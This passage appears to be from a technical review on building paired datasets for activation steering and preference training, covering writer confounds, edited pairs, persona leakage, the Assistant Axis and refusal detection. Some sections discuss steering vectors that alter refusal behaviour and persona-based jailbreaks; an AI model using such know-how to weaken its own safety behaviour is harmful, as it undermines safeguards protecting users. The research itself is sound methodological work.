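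Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested such pairs in safety training. For six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they built preference data from the same 10,000 prompts in several ways. In one dataset, GPT-4o wrote every chosen reply and the model being trained wrote every rejected one. In another, the model being trained wrote several replies, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. After DPO, the researchers tried 100 harmful requests on each model and counted an attack as successful only if a GPT-4o judge gave the reply the top score for harmfulness. Models were safest when both replies in each training pair were their own, and least safe when a stronger model had written the chosen replies.

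The training curves suggest a reason. With GPT-4o on the chosen side, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier separated chosen from rejected replies by a wide margin. The models apparently learned GPT-4o's surface style, which was enough to minimize the loss, and learned little about safety. General benchmarks did not reveal the problem, since Llama 3.1 8B's average score was between 0.56 and 0.58 with every dataset.

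These datasets differed in how familiar the text was as well as in who wrote it, because a model's own replies are closer to what it would produce anyway. In two other datasets, a reward model chose from the replies of six or eleven models, so that no single writer supplied a whole side. The results were better than with a stronger model on the chosen side but worse than with the model's own replies, so unfamiliar text may cause part of the damage. For general preference tuning, *AIR* (2025) reports the best results with one reply from the model in training and one from another model. Mixing writers creates no confound as long as each writer's replies are chosen about as often as they are rejected.

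For a narrow target such as a personality trait, having one writer produce both replies in a pair seems to work better. One project trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to be high or low in each of the "Big Five" personality traits. At first, a teacher model wrote the chosen reply in character, and the rejected reply came from the model being trained. The developers then had the teacher write both, which gave a cleaner direction, reduced the correlations between traits, and helped the high and low versions of a trait move the model in opposite directions.

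Removing a confound accounts for all three improvements. Suppose the trait contributes 3 units, and the difference between the teacher's writing and the trained model's contributes 4 units at right angles to it. Training for high agreeableness then pushes the model along (3, 4), and training for low agreeableness pushes it along (−3, 4). These directions should be opposite, but their cosine is 0.28, so they point partly the same way. When one writer produces both sides of each pair, the writing difference cancels and the cosine is −1.

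Something other than the traits still affected the model. The developers also trained a control version meant to leave all five traits unchanged, and it changed how often the model wrongly apologised almost as much as the high-agreeableness version did.

Replies from a single model can also differ consistently if its instructions differ. According to *Icon$^{2}$* (2025), system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" and "You are an unhelpful assistant" can leave systematic patterns in the replies, even though the training data doesn't include the prompts. Changing sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the text is, can do the same. Developers of preference data therefore commonly sample several replies under identical settings, then rank them.

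Steering datasets usually can't do this, because a model with ordinary instructions rarely flatters a bad essay enough. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) describes a compromise called a bridging pair, which combines one reply from a guided model with one from an unguided model. These replies are harder to tell apart than two guided ones, which can be useful in training. But only the guided reply has the style that comes with guidance, so a steering vector would contain that style. Using two system prompts that are identical except for the trait is safer and makes traces of role-play easier to spot.

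### Independent answers or an edited copy

Two answers that one model writes independently still differ in structure, examples and order. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes avoiding this by editing one answer to produce the other. In its method, CLAIR, the model being trained writes the rejected answer. A stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, then improves that answer with as few changes as possible, and the revision becomes the chosen answer.

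The same method can produce the essay pair. The flattering reply was, "This is a wonderful essay. Your argument is clear and persuasive, and I would not change a word." A minimal edit gives, "This is an unfinished essay. Your argument is unclear and repetitive, and I would change the second paragraph." Both have 18 words, which removes the length gap. Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either, rises from 0.08 for the original pair to 0.41. However, the edited reply barely tells the student what to do next, which the original candid reply did.

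D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared CLAIR with three other ways of building pairs from the same 32,000 prompts. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on each dataset and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The gains below are in percentage points over the model's starting score of 41.45%, measured at the best of 18 checkpoints.

| How the pairs arise | Jaccard similarity | Edit distance (characters) | Gain with DPO | Gain with best objective |
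|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model revises the model's answer (CLAIR) | 0.43 | 1,108 | 0.55 | 7.65 |
| Judge ranks two answers from the model | 0.39 | 1,258 | 4.00 | 4.65 |
| Judge ranks answers from other models | 0.18 | 1,203 | 1.10 | 2.70 |
| Stronger model writes its own answer | 0.24 | 1,607 | −5.00 | 2.45 |

Revised pairs have an overlap of 0.43, only slightly higher than the 0.39 for two answers from the same model. Most of the overlap therefore comes from having the same model write both answers.

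The fairest test of editing itself compares the revisions with the answers that the stronger model wrote from scratch. GPT-4-turbo supplies the chosen side in both datasets, and the model in training supplies the rejected side. The revised pairs did better by 5.55 points with DPO and by 9.35 points with APO-zero, an objective that the team designed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\,\sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_l)\big)$$

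APO-zero separately raises the chosen answer's likelihood and lowers the rejected answer's, whereas DPO's loss can fall even when both answers become less likely.

The case for editing is weaker when the revised pairs are compared with pairs of the model's own answers ranked by a judge. The judge-ranked pairs did clearly better with DPO, while the revised pairs led by 3 points with APO-zero, but by only 0.6 on a second version of the benchmark. These results give a developer who plans to use plain DPO little reason to expect a benefit from editing.

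CLAIR pairs also differ in more than one thing. The reviser was told to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging. In the published example, GPT-4-turbo corrected a count of Paris restaurants in a table but also added a remark on the city's status as a culinary capital. The team discarded revisions that changed the length too much, yet DPO on the remaining pairs made the model's answers 966 characters longer on average, compared with 341 for the judge-ranked pairs. Instructions for a steering dataset should name one behaviour to change and require the length to stay the same.

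Another weakness is that only the chosen side is edited, so the reviser's style remains in the parts it changed. The image pairs in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* avoid this. A generator makes a baseline picture, and an editor changes one copy towards each pole, so both sides are edited. Text pairs could start from a neutral draft in the same way.

Later results, such as the safety experiments of Wang, Chen and colleagues, support the warning about two writers more clearly than they support editing. Hundia and colleagues abandoned editing for their steering data. Changing a few words can turn praise into criticism, but it can do little to change a behaviour that shapes the whole plan of a reply.

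### Starkly different sides

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, instead told an OpenAI model to write replies that were "STARKLY, UNMISTAKABLY different" in the target trait. A neutral reply had to score between 5 and 20 for the trait and a positive one between 90 and 100. They collected roughly 4,000 to 4,900 pairs each for humour, sadness, rudeness and excitement.

Contrast this strong makes the target component large compared with the noise and makes it easy to tell which side of a pair is which. Steering with the ordinary difference of means raised a judge's score for excitement by 41 points out of 100 in Llama 3.2 1B and by 90 points in Phi-3.5-mini. Without a comparison against milder pairs, it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the strong contrast.

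The instructions, however, specified much more than the trait. The neutral reply had to be short, formal and impersonal, use the passive voice where possible, and give the minimum of information. The positive reply had to add examples, context and flourishes. In one published pair, on how to start learning photography, the neutral reply has 16 words and the excited one has about 90. Only the excited reply covers exposure, phone cameras and photography communities. An excitement vector built from such pairs therefore also captures length, informality and extra advice.

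Because all four traits have the same kind of neutral side, their vectors also share these extras. Suppose humour and sadness are unrelated and contribute 3 units each in perpendicular directions, while the move from terse to expansive writing adds 4 units to both vectors. The cosine between the vectors is then 16/25, or 0.64. A researcher might conclude that the model represents humour and sadness as closely related, when the similarity comes from the template.

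The labels in the template's worked example for conciseness also contradict the comment beneath them. The brief reply is labelled "neutral" and the rambling one "positive", but the comment has them the other way round. Because a template shapes thousands of pairs, it deserves a more careful check than any single pair.

A strong contrast doesn't require any of these side differences. The excited and neutral replies could each give the same four pieces of photography advice in 60 words. Once the rest is equal, dataset builders can measure how strong the contrast needs to be.

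### What the negative side contains

Braun notes that the negative side of a pair may show either the opposite of the target behaviour or only its absence. For example, pairing a flattering reply with a hostile one would produce a different vector from pairing it with a plain one.

Suppose the first coordinate measures flattery, the second measures anger, and a plain reply is at the origin. If a flattering reply is at (3, 0) and its opposite is at (−3, 0), pairing the flattering reply with its opposite instead of the plain reply doubles the length of the vector without adding noise, which helps as much as using four times as many pairs. But hostile replies tend to be angry too. If they are at (−3, 4), the vector becomes (6, −4), and a developer who subtracts it to make feedback less flattering will also make it angrier.

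Some opposites are hard for a model to produce. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed a separate vector for each pole of the Big Five traits. Opposing poles had strongly negative cosine similarities, as expected, but the vectors were not equally effective. At a multiplier of 2, the vector for carelessness raised a judge's score for that trait from 2.8 to 96.2 out of 100, while the vector for self-interest raised its score only from 7.7 to 20.8. Feng and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to safety training. If a dataset relies on such a model to act selfishly, the selfish side of its pairs may be weak.

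The candid reply in the essay pair leaves out the flattery but also adds criticism, so it is neither the opposite of flattery nor its plain absence. If every prompt contains a weak essay, the flattering reply always includes praise and the candid reply always includes criticism, so the vector partly represents praise. Negative steering would then make the model criticise good essays too. Including strong essays fixes this. For a strong essay, the candid reply is "Your argument holds together, and the second example is the best part," and the flattering reply is that it is the finest essay ever written on the subject.

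A vector for a single concept also depends on what the concept is compared with. In experiments on whether models can detect a concept injected into their activations, researchers typically record the activation after the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtract the average for other words, in one case 100 of them. Suppose one coordinate stands for finance and another for serving ordinary customers, with "bank" at (3, 2), "treasury" at (3, −2) and the average of many unrelated nouns at (0, 0). Compared with the unrelated nouns, "bank" has the vector (3, 2), which is mostly finance. Compared with "treasury", it has the vector (0, 4), with no finance component. The cosine between the two vectors is only 0.55, although both could fairly be called the bank vector.

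In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) deliberately compare words with related meanings. Each side of a pair is a list of clues for a word-guessing game. The clues for "bank" might be money, finance, teller and account, and those for "treasury" money, finance, bonds and reserve. The shared clues keep both lists in the same area of meaning, so only the other clues separate the words. Filters remove lists that give the answer away, near-duplicates, and pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens, among other faults. About 130 of every 500 pairs remain.

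The resulting vectors were precise. On a 0-to-2 scale of how far a completion moved towards the target word, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.28 on sentences that already suggested the target, 0.66 on sentences that suggested the comparison word and 0.18 on unrelated ones. Averaging the vectors for several comparison words, including "treasury", "lender" and "brokerage", gave a vector with a wider range, which also worked on "mortgage", a word the researchers hadn't used. Naming a vector by both of its sides, as in "flattery rather than candour", helps because "flattery" alone leaves out half of the definition.

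### The choice of generator model

The model that writes the material seems to matter less than the way the pairs are set up. Feng and colleagues had one model, the generator, write opposite system prompts for each trait, while the model to be steered wrote the replies. They repeated the work with four generators and steered Llama 3 8B with each set of vectors. The mean scores on PersonalityBench, a test of how well a model expresses a given personality, were:

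| Generator of the system prompts | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5 1B | 8.93 |

Even the smallest generator beat simple prompting, at 8.39, and the largest nearly matched fine-tuning, at 9.61. The set-up may partly explain why weaker generators still worked. The steered model writes both replies, so the generator's style never enters the activations directly, and a weaker generator only gives less suitable instructions.

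The project on Big Five traits is a harder test because the teacher model writes the actual replies. Its developers replaced the teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, with DeepSeek-V3.2 and found that the trained models behaved essentially the same. Because the same teacher writes both sides of each pair, most of its habits would cancel out whichever model was used.

The PersonalityBench scores measure only how well the steered model expresses the intended personality. Two generators could get the same score even if their pairs have different confounds, for instance if one tends to write positive system prompts that call for longer replies. A developer who switches generators should therefore check the new pairs as carefully as the old ones.

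## Removing traces of the assigned persona

When a model writes both sides of a pair under opposite system prompts, traces of those prompts can remain in the answers or activations. This persona leakage can separate the two sides as reliably as the target behaviour does, and the usual filter for such data isn't designed to remove it.

### The common recipe and its filter

Chen and colleagues published the recipe in 2025 for computing "persona vectors". *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. A strong model first writes five pairs of opposite system prompts for a trait, forty questions, and a scoring guide for a judge. To build the vector, the model under study answers half of the questions ten times each under every prompt, which gives 1,000 answers per side. An LLM judge scores every answer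 for the trait, and the researchers discard those that don't match their prompt. The vector is the difference of means over the remaining answers.

The cut-off is usually 50 out of 100. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) generated 400 answers from five prompt pairs and 40 questions. It kept answers to positive prompts that scored above 50 for the trait, and answers to negative prompts that scored below 50. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) also required a coherence score of at least 50.

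A filter based on a judge's flattery ratings can keep answers that reveal the assigned persona. Suppose the flattering prompt produces "As your biggest admirer, I think this essay is wonderful." The judge will rate this high for flattery, so it stays in the data. If the opposing prompt produces "As a strict examiner, I find your position unclear," the judge will rate it low, so it stays too. The filter can also increase the share of such answers. If 30% of the answers reveal the persona, and 95% of those pass compared with 60% of the others, they make up about 40% of what is left.

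The filter removes answers in which the model doesn't adopt the assigned persona. Kocielnik and colleagues left it out when they built a vector for risk-taking. They used five fixed prompt templates and twelve questions, with one answer per combination, for 60 answers on each side. They gave examples of the resulting problems but did not measure them. OLMo, one of their four models, began with "As an AI, I don't have personal experiences" under both the bold and the cautious prompt. Other answers just repeated the adjective from the prompt.

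They write that the original filter would have made both kinds of answer eligible for removal. That is plausible for the first kind but doubtful for the second. In one sample, Qwen explains how it handles deadlines "given my cautious and risk-averse nature". A judge rating risk-taking would give this answer a low score, which is correct for a cautious prompt, so the answer would probably not be eligible for removal.

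The questions caused a further problem because the researchers had written them to probe the Big Five traits. Several were about planning and deadlines, so the bold answers were also the disorganised ones. Yet steering towards risk raised the model's self-reported conscientiousness, along with its scores on the other four traits. Someone reading the answers would not have predicted this. The vector also failed to change the model's choices in two risk-taking tasks. The missing filter is probably not the reason, because vectors computed directly from written trait descriptions failed to change them too.

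### How leakage appears

The most obvious trace is an answer that names the trait or role, as in "Since I always see the best in people's work, let me say that this essay is wonderful." Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, searched for such phrases in data for six occupational roles, including a cashier, an athlete and a mergers lawyer. Of the answers used for Llama 3.1 8B's vectors, 20% to 28% named the role, depending on the sampling temperature, while Qwen2.5 7B's answers almost never did. All these answers had passed a judge's check for role expression and coherence. Llama's answers named the role more often when the question was outside the role's field, perhaps because a model playing an athlete has few other ways to show the role when asked about company law.

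An answer can also play a character without naming it. "Oh, what a triumph! Bards shall sing of your views on blazers!" is flattery in the style of a courtier in a play, but a developer who wants to reduce flattery is usually worried about an assistant that calls a weak essay "really strong" in its normal voice. In the risk-taking data, Qwen's bold persona spends a free afternoon doing skateboard tricks. This answer shows boldness, but the model is also pretending to have a human life.

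Leakage can occur even when the text is clean. For example, the instruction "You flatter every writer" may still be in the model's context when the researcher records activations for the reply "This is a wonderful essay". Each token's activation depends on all the earlier text, so averaging over only the reply's tokens still leaves a trace of the instruction. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) runs the persona prompt and the response through the model together and averages the activations over the response in this way. Zhong and Li read the activation at the last token before the answer, so their vector captures only the effect of the prompts, and the judge's scores affect only how often each prompt counts.

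Kocielnik and colleagues show how much an instruction's wording can matter. They computed some of their vectors from system prompts about a card game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible", reading the activation where the model states its choice. After they removed a set of directions for surface cues, including large quantities, these vectors kept only 32% of their effect on the model's choices. Vectors computed from the model's own choices, with no written instruction to take risks, kept 74%.

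### Playing a character or being the assistant

If only one side of each pair is in character, the steering vector partly encodes the difference between playing a character and being an ordinary assistant. Suppose the flattering answers have 3 more units of flattery than the candid ones, but also have 4 units of role-play while the candid ones have 1. With flattery as the first coordinate and role-play as the second, the vector is (3, 3), and its cosine with pure flattery is 0.71. If both sides had 4 units of role-play, the role-play component would cancel.

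Such an imbalance is likely because an assistant often already behaves in the opposite way to an undesirable trait. The opposites in Wu and Henriksson's list of traits include good, polite, factual and candid, and a model doesn't need to play a role to be polite, as it does to be evil.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that a role-play direction exists. They chose 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each with the help of a language model. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another 1,200 answers came from the ordinary assistant, with neutral system prompts or none.

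A judge sorted the answers into three groups. In "fully role-playing" answers, the model took on the role and never mentioned being an AI. In "somewhat role-playing" answers, it still identified as an AI but showed some attributes of the role. The researchers discarded the third group, which contained refusals and answers that ignored the role. They averaged the activations separately for the other two groups, so a single role could produce two vectors.

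The main axis of variation among these vectors ran from roles such as bard and ghost to roles such as evaluator and consultant. Role positions on this axis correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The ordinary assistant was 3% of the range from one end of this axis, but at least 27% from the nearest end on the other leading axes. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the ordinary assistant minus the average of the fully role-playing vectors. Its cosine similarity with the main axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

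Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt a new identity. When asked where it came from, Qwen in the role of an economist normally named its developer, but with steering it described being born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. A flattery vector that contains this component would presumably make a model's responses theatrical in some of the same ways.

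The component can also mislead a developer who subtracts the vector. Subtracting (3, 3) reduces flattery and also moves the model towards the ordinary assistant. In Lu and colleagues' tests, steering towards the assistant substantially reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. A developer who saw a similar drop after subtracting the vector might wrongly attribute it to the reduction in flattery.

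This evidence about trait vectors is indirect. When the researchers repeated the procedure with 240 traits, the vectors for "dramatic" and "enigmatic" pointed away from the assistant, while those for "transparent" and "grounded" pointed towards it. But a dramatic manner is unlike an assistant's, so even a vector built from clean data would point away from the assistant. Although the study shows that system prompts can move a model along this direction, it does not measure how much of the direction enters a vector built from opposite traits.

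### More direct tests

How much of the assistant direction ends up in a steering vector seems to depend on what the negative side contains. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) contrasted the assistant with five roles from the far end of the Assistant Axis. The difference of means had a cosine of 0.83 with the published axis, as expected from that choice of roles. Zhong and Li instructed the models to be compliant on one side and the opposite on the other. Their vector had a cosine of only 0.10 with the assistant direction in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, so that direction accounts for less than 2% of its squared length. The cosines are probably low because both sides had an instruction about character, but the result covers only one trait.

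Sampedro Mazon and colleagues compared each role with the model's default prompt, so all six of their vectors contain the difference between having a role and having none. The direction common to all six accounted for 36% to 76% of each vector's squared length in Qwen and 65% to 84% in Llama. When they steered Qwen, the whole vector raised the share of answers fully in role by 22.8 percentage points, the role-specific part alone by 16.9, the common part alone by 4.4, and a random direction by 2.4. So the common part is large but contributes little to the intended effect. Its other effects on the model are unknown, and nobody has yet compared it with the Assistant Axis.

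For the roles tested, answers that named the role distorted Llama's vectors only slightly. After those answers were removed and the vectors rebuilt, the cosine between the old and new vectors was never below 0.945, and the vectors for the mergers lawyer and the law professor were about three degrees further apart. The remaining answers may still have revealed the role in other ways.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) examined what trait vectors contain using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers two models at once. A feature for elaborate, dramatic prose was among the ten closest to each of the "evil" and "hallucinating" vectors. Inventing facts doesn't require dramatic prose, and the paper suggests that the feature may reflect role-playing shared by both vectors. However, no feature had a cosine similarity above 0.4 with any of the vectors,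 so this one can be only a modest part of them.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares a sycophancy vector with vectors for roles such as a skeptic. The sycophancy vector comes from the method of Panickssery and colleagues, which assigns no role, and its cosine similarity with each role vector was below 0.17 in absolute value.

None of these studies compared versions of the same trait vector built from answers that reveal the persona and from answers that don't, which would settle the question. The results so far suggest that role-play makes up much of the vector when one side of each pair comes from the assistant with no persona instructions, and perhaps only a small part when both sides have matching instructions.

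### Leakage in character training

Preference data for training a character often contain an unbalanced contrast, in which only the chosen reply is in character. *Opening the black box of character training* (Lambert, 2025) describes a method in which GLM-4.5-Air writes the chosen reply with a "constitution" in its context, a list of first-person statements that define the character. The base model writes the rejected reply without a constitution. DPO can therefore reward role-play along with the intended traits. The two replies also come from different models, a problem that the project on Big Five traits later corrected. Leaving the constitution out of the training prompts prevents the persona from leaking through the context, but it can still leak through the wording of the chosen replies.

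According to Lambert, training a character into a model is easy, but making the data match the developer's intentions is hard. He writes that data meant to enforce a personality can easily go "wrong in an unexpected way", but gives no figures for how often this happens.

His team also developed a test that could reveal unintended traits after training. The prompt offers the model two traits and tells it to adopt one without revealing its choice, and a judge works out which one it adopted. Repeating this thousands of times produces a ranking of the model's preferred traits. After a model was trained on a "loving" character, gentleness and harmony rose most in its ranking, as intended. If bluntness had risen too, the developer would have had a reason to reread the data.

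### Checking for leakage and repairing it

A text search finds the most obvious leaks. For the essay data, the search list would include the main words of both system prompts ("flatter", "admirer", "candid"), openings such as "As a" and "As someone who", and stage directions between asterisks. The leakage filter for the word-guessing data of Wang and colleagues also catches variants and near-synonyms of the contrasted words, and GPT-4o then checks the remaining pairs again. Behaviour data need more judgement, since a candid reply may legitimately contain the word "honest". But if every candid reply opens with "To be honest", the phrase distinguishes the two sides of the pairs as well as a role name would.

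Deleting every leaking answer can leave too little data. When Sampedro Mazon and colleagues did this for the athlete, some versions of the vector were left with only one to five answers from outside the athlete's field. Agreement between repeated runs fell to a cosine of 0.45 in the worst case. Vectors that kept at least 60 such answers hardly changed. It is safer to generate replacements, with an added instruction not to mention the role or the trait.

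To find subtler role-playing, a developer can generate answers under four system prompts and ask a judge to guess which prompt produced each answer. One prompt assigns no role, and the others assign the role of an admirer, a salesman or a courtier. All four ask for flattery, because that trait is supposed to show and detecting it wouldn't reveal a leaked role. If the judge picks the right prompt much more often than one time in four, the role is leaking. Lambert's team used a similar classifier to guess which of 11 characters had written an answer, but counted correct guesses as success, so answers that name their character would score very well.

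Much of a judge's success at identifying a role can come from answers that name it. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues asked a judge which of six roles Llama had been given, based on its answers to questions outside that role's field. The judge identified the role 31.6 percentage points more often when it was assigned by a system prompt than when it was induced by steering. Excluding answers that named a role reduced the gap to 10.3 points.

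Neither check can detect a system prompt's effect if it appears only in the activations. To test for that, the researcher can run the finished answers through the model again without the instructions, as Hundia and colleagues did, and compute a second vector. If the cosine between the two vectors is near 1, the instructions had little effect on the vector's direction. A low cosine is harder to interpret because the model may hardly ever write the flattering reply without the instructions, and the activations may partly reflect that.

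High cosines between the vectors for several unrelated traits can reveal a shared component. For example, the terse neutral replies could raise the cosine between the vectors for humour and sadness. Comparing each vector with the same model's Assistant Axis would show whether the shared component is role-play. Overlap is a reason to inspect the data, but it doesn't prove leakage, because some traits are related in their own right. Feng and colleagues found a cosine of 0.60 between their vectors for nervousness and carelessness, and steering towards nervousness raised carelessness by 18% as much as it raised nervousness.

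Subtracting the shared component from finished vectors can weaken or even reverse their steering effect. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) made all its personality vectors perpendicular to one another and lost much of the steering effect, so it separated only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. In a speech model, *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) removed the direction that its emotion vectors shared, and steering towards anger then produced less anger than no steering. The role vectors in Qwen lost less, keeping about three quarters of their effect.

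Repairing the pairs avoids that risk. The developer can give both sides the same neutral persona, as in "You are a teacher who flatters students" and "You are a teacher who is candid with students". Both prompts ask the model to play a character, so most of the effects of playing one should cancel out. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe a third person, Alex, and ask what Alex would do. Using such a description on both sides would also keep the ordinary assistant out of the contrast.

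Paired responses can differ in more than the intended trait even when their prompts match. Kocielnik and colleagues used the same five templates for both sides and changed only the description of the trait. When Ministral was asked how it likes to spend a free afternoon, the bold persona talked of going to a casino, while the cautious one replied that it has no free time in the usual sense because its existence depends on data. The bold persona answered as a human and the cautious one as an AI assistant, a mismatch that is obvious to anyone who reads the two answers together.

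## Removing refusals, repetition and broken text

A writer model sometimes refuses to play its assigned character, more often when the trait is undesirable, because safety training has taught it to. In an example from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 27B has a system prompt for an evil persona. It replies that it is "programmed to be a harmless AI assistant", rejects the role and recommends empathy and personal growth. In a dataset for an "evil" vector, this reply would be among the positive examples, whereas a prompt for a kind persona gives the model no reason to refuse.

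*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) measured such an imbalance in a fact-checking system. A model wrote documents about 500 claims under four kinds of instruction. It refused to write 5.3% of the documents when told to support the claims, but only 0.1% under each of the other instructions, including one to criticise the claims.

Suppose each evil reply contributes 3 units of evil, each refusal contributes 5 units of refusing and no evil, and the kind side never refuses. If 20% of the replies on the evil side are refusals, the vector is (2.4, 1.0) instead of (3, 0), and its cosine with pure evil is 0.92. A developer who subtracts this vector to make a model safer also makes it refuse less, so it may comply with more harmful requests. Preference tuning has the same problem if refusals end up among the rejected replies.

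Developers have to count refusals in the text, because a vector's cosine with a known refusal direction can't show whether refusals contaminated the data. Some traits are related to refusing anyway. Zhong and Li found cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen between their compliant-persona vector and the refusal direction, as one would expect of compliance. A check for role-play could also easily miss refusals, since the refusal direction had cosines of only −0.12 and −0.06 with the assistant direction.

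### Counting refusals by side

One overall refusal rate hides the imbalance, and even separate rates for the two sides don't show which pairs are affected. A cross-table does. For 500 invented pairs, it might look like this:

| | Negative side answers | Negative side refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Positive side answers | 395 | 5 |
| Positive side refuses | 90 | 10 |

Refusals make up 20% of the positive responses and 3% of the negative ones. Only the 395 pairs with no refusals show the intended contrast. In the 10 pairs where both responses are refusals, the two texts hardly differ, so these pairs mainly shorten the vector.

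If one response in a pair is a refusal, the developer should remove the whole pair. Refusals tend to cluster on sensitive topics. In the fact-checking data, they affected 94 of the 500 claims under the supportive instruction and between 2 and 5 under the others. Suppose 20 of 100 prompts concern drugs, the topic moves the activation by 10 units, and the model refuses all 20 on the positive side. Deleting only the refusals leaves a topic average of 0 on the positive side and 2 on the negative side, so the vector points away from drugs by 2 units. Deleting both halves of those pairs removes this component but leaves no pairs about drugs. A developer who needs that topic can reword the prompts and generate both sides again.

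Both sides need checking, even if one seems unlikely to fail. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes data for training a model to refuse a narrow set of harmful requests and answer harmless ones on the same topics. At first, the developers verified the refusals but not the answers to harmless requests. In a later version, they generated new prompts and kept only answers they had verified as non-refusals.

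### Rules for detecting a refusal

The simplest rule checks the start of a reply for stock refusal phrases. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) applied a published phrase list to 256 examples from a safety-training dataset and found that most replies containing a refusal opened with it and then gave a reason. It therefore makes sense to check the opening, although a phrase list misses refusals that are worded differently.

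Phrase lists also flag replies that aren't refusals. The candid reply in the essay pair begins "I can't tell which side you are on", so a list containing "I can't" would flag it. These false alarms would fall mostly on the candid side, so the cross-table would show an imbalance that doesn't exist. Requiring a verb such as "help" or "provide" after "I can't" avoids this error.

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule to sort safety-training examples into two groups, or poles. A reply counted as a refusal if it opened as one. It counted as compliance if it answered and its first 300 characters, roughly 50 words, contained no refusal or deflection. They dropped everything else, including replies that opened politely and declined in the second sentence. Dropping doubtful cases suits a steering dataset because each vector needed only 128 examples per pole.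 A reply that declined only after 60 words of sympathy would still pass as compliance.

The refusal pole also contains replies that few people would call refusals. When asked whether it can love or hate someone, one model replies that as an artificial intelligence it has no feelings, which answers the question. This reply is from Do-Not-Answer, the dataset that produced the weakest vector. Bodin and colleagues measured the share of prompts that each vector could switch from compliance to refusal or back at some steering strength. On the Tülu 3 8B model, the average was 0.73 for Do-Not-Answer and at least 0.92 for the other six datasets. Disclaimers may partly explain the gap, but the datasets also differ in topics and writers.

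An LLM judge can recognise refusals that use no stock phrase. To score steered outputs, the team had Gemma 2 27B classify each reply as a refusal, compliance, off-topic text or gibberish. They compared its refusal labels with a search for explicit phrases on 28,400 replies to harmless requests. The two methods agreed on 85.2% of replies, but the judge labelled 46.3% as refusals and the search labelled 34.4%. These figures imply that only the judge flagged about 13.4% of all replies and only the search flagged about 1.5%, so the search missed 29% of the judge's refusals. Some of that gap arises because the judge's prompt also counted deflecting and moralising as refusing. Without human labels, the comparison can't show which method was more accurate.

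For most behaviour datasets, it is reasonable to run a phrase search and then have a judge check the remaining replies. The judge's prompt should state how to treat partial refusals and AI disclaimers, because the rules differ on these.

A researcher who reads the activation at the end of the prompt, as Bodin and colleagues did, uses the reply only to sort the prompts. The labels should then reflect whether the steered model itself would refuse. In two selections of 128 prompts from the refusal pole of one dataset, Tülu refused 91% and 80%, so the recorded replies mislabelled some prompts for that model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) avoids this problem by sampling 25 outputs for each of 1,946 prompts. An automatic evaluator scored each output from 0 to 1 for harmful compliance. A prompt counted as refusing if at least 80% of its outputs scored below 0.2, and as complying if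 at least 80% scored above 0.8. The researchers discarded the remaining prompts.

### A refusal rate of 72% on both sides

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) studied HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 169,000 conversations, each with a chosen and a rejected final reply. They report refusal rates of 72–73% for both chosen and rejected replies and conclude that refusal does little to distinguish the two. These rates are surprisingly high. The paper prints three examples, and none of their six final replies is an outright refusal, although one begins by hedging.

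The description of the detector specifies only that its output is "binary or probabilistic", so we can only infer what it measured. The printed chosen and rejected texts each contain the entire conversation, which is identical up to the last reply. The reported average lengths, 956 and 940 characters, also suggest whole conversations, since the printed final replies are all under 400 characters. A loose keyword search over whole conversations would match "You can't actually do all of these", from an earlier turn about pranks, in both the chosen and rejected texts.

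When a refusal detector reads the whole conversation, the turns shared by the chosen and rejected examples can hide a large difference between their final replies. Suppose the earlier turns trigger the detector in 70% of conversations, and the final reply is a refusal in 10% of chosen examples and 5% of rejected ones. The detector then flags 73% of chosen examples and 71.5% of rejected ones, although refusals are twice as common among the chosen replies.

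Even if the refusal rates were correct and equal on both sides, they wouldn't show that refusals are harmless. If each side refused 72.5% of the time, independently of the other, exactly one side would refuse in about 40% of pairs. To find those pairs, a developer should run the detector on the final replies alone and cross-tabulate refusals by side.

### When refusal is the target behaviour

A dataset meant to capture refusal needs refusals on the positive side, and the main risk is that the two sides also differ in some other way. In Bodin and colleagues' data, the refused requests are mostly harmful and the answered ones harmless, so the vector may represent the harmfulness of the request as much as refusal. Models also refuse for different reasons, such as not knowing the answer.

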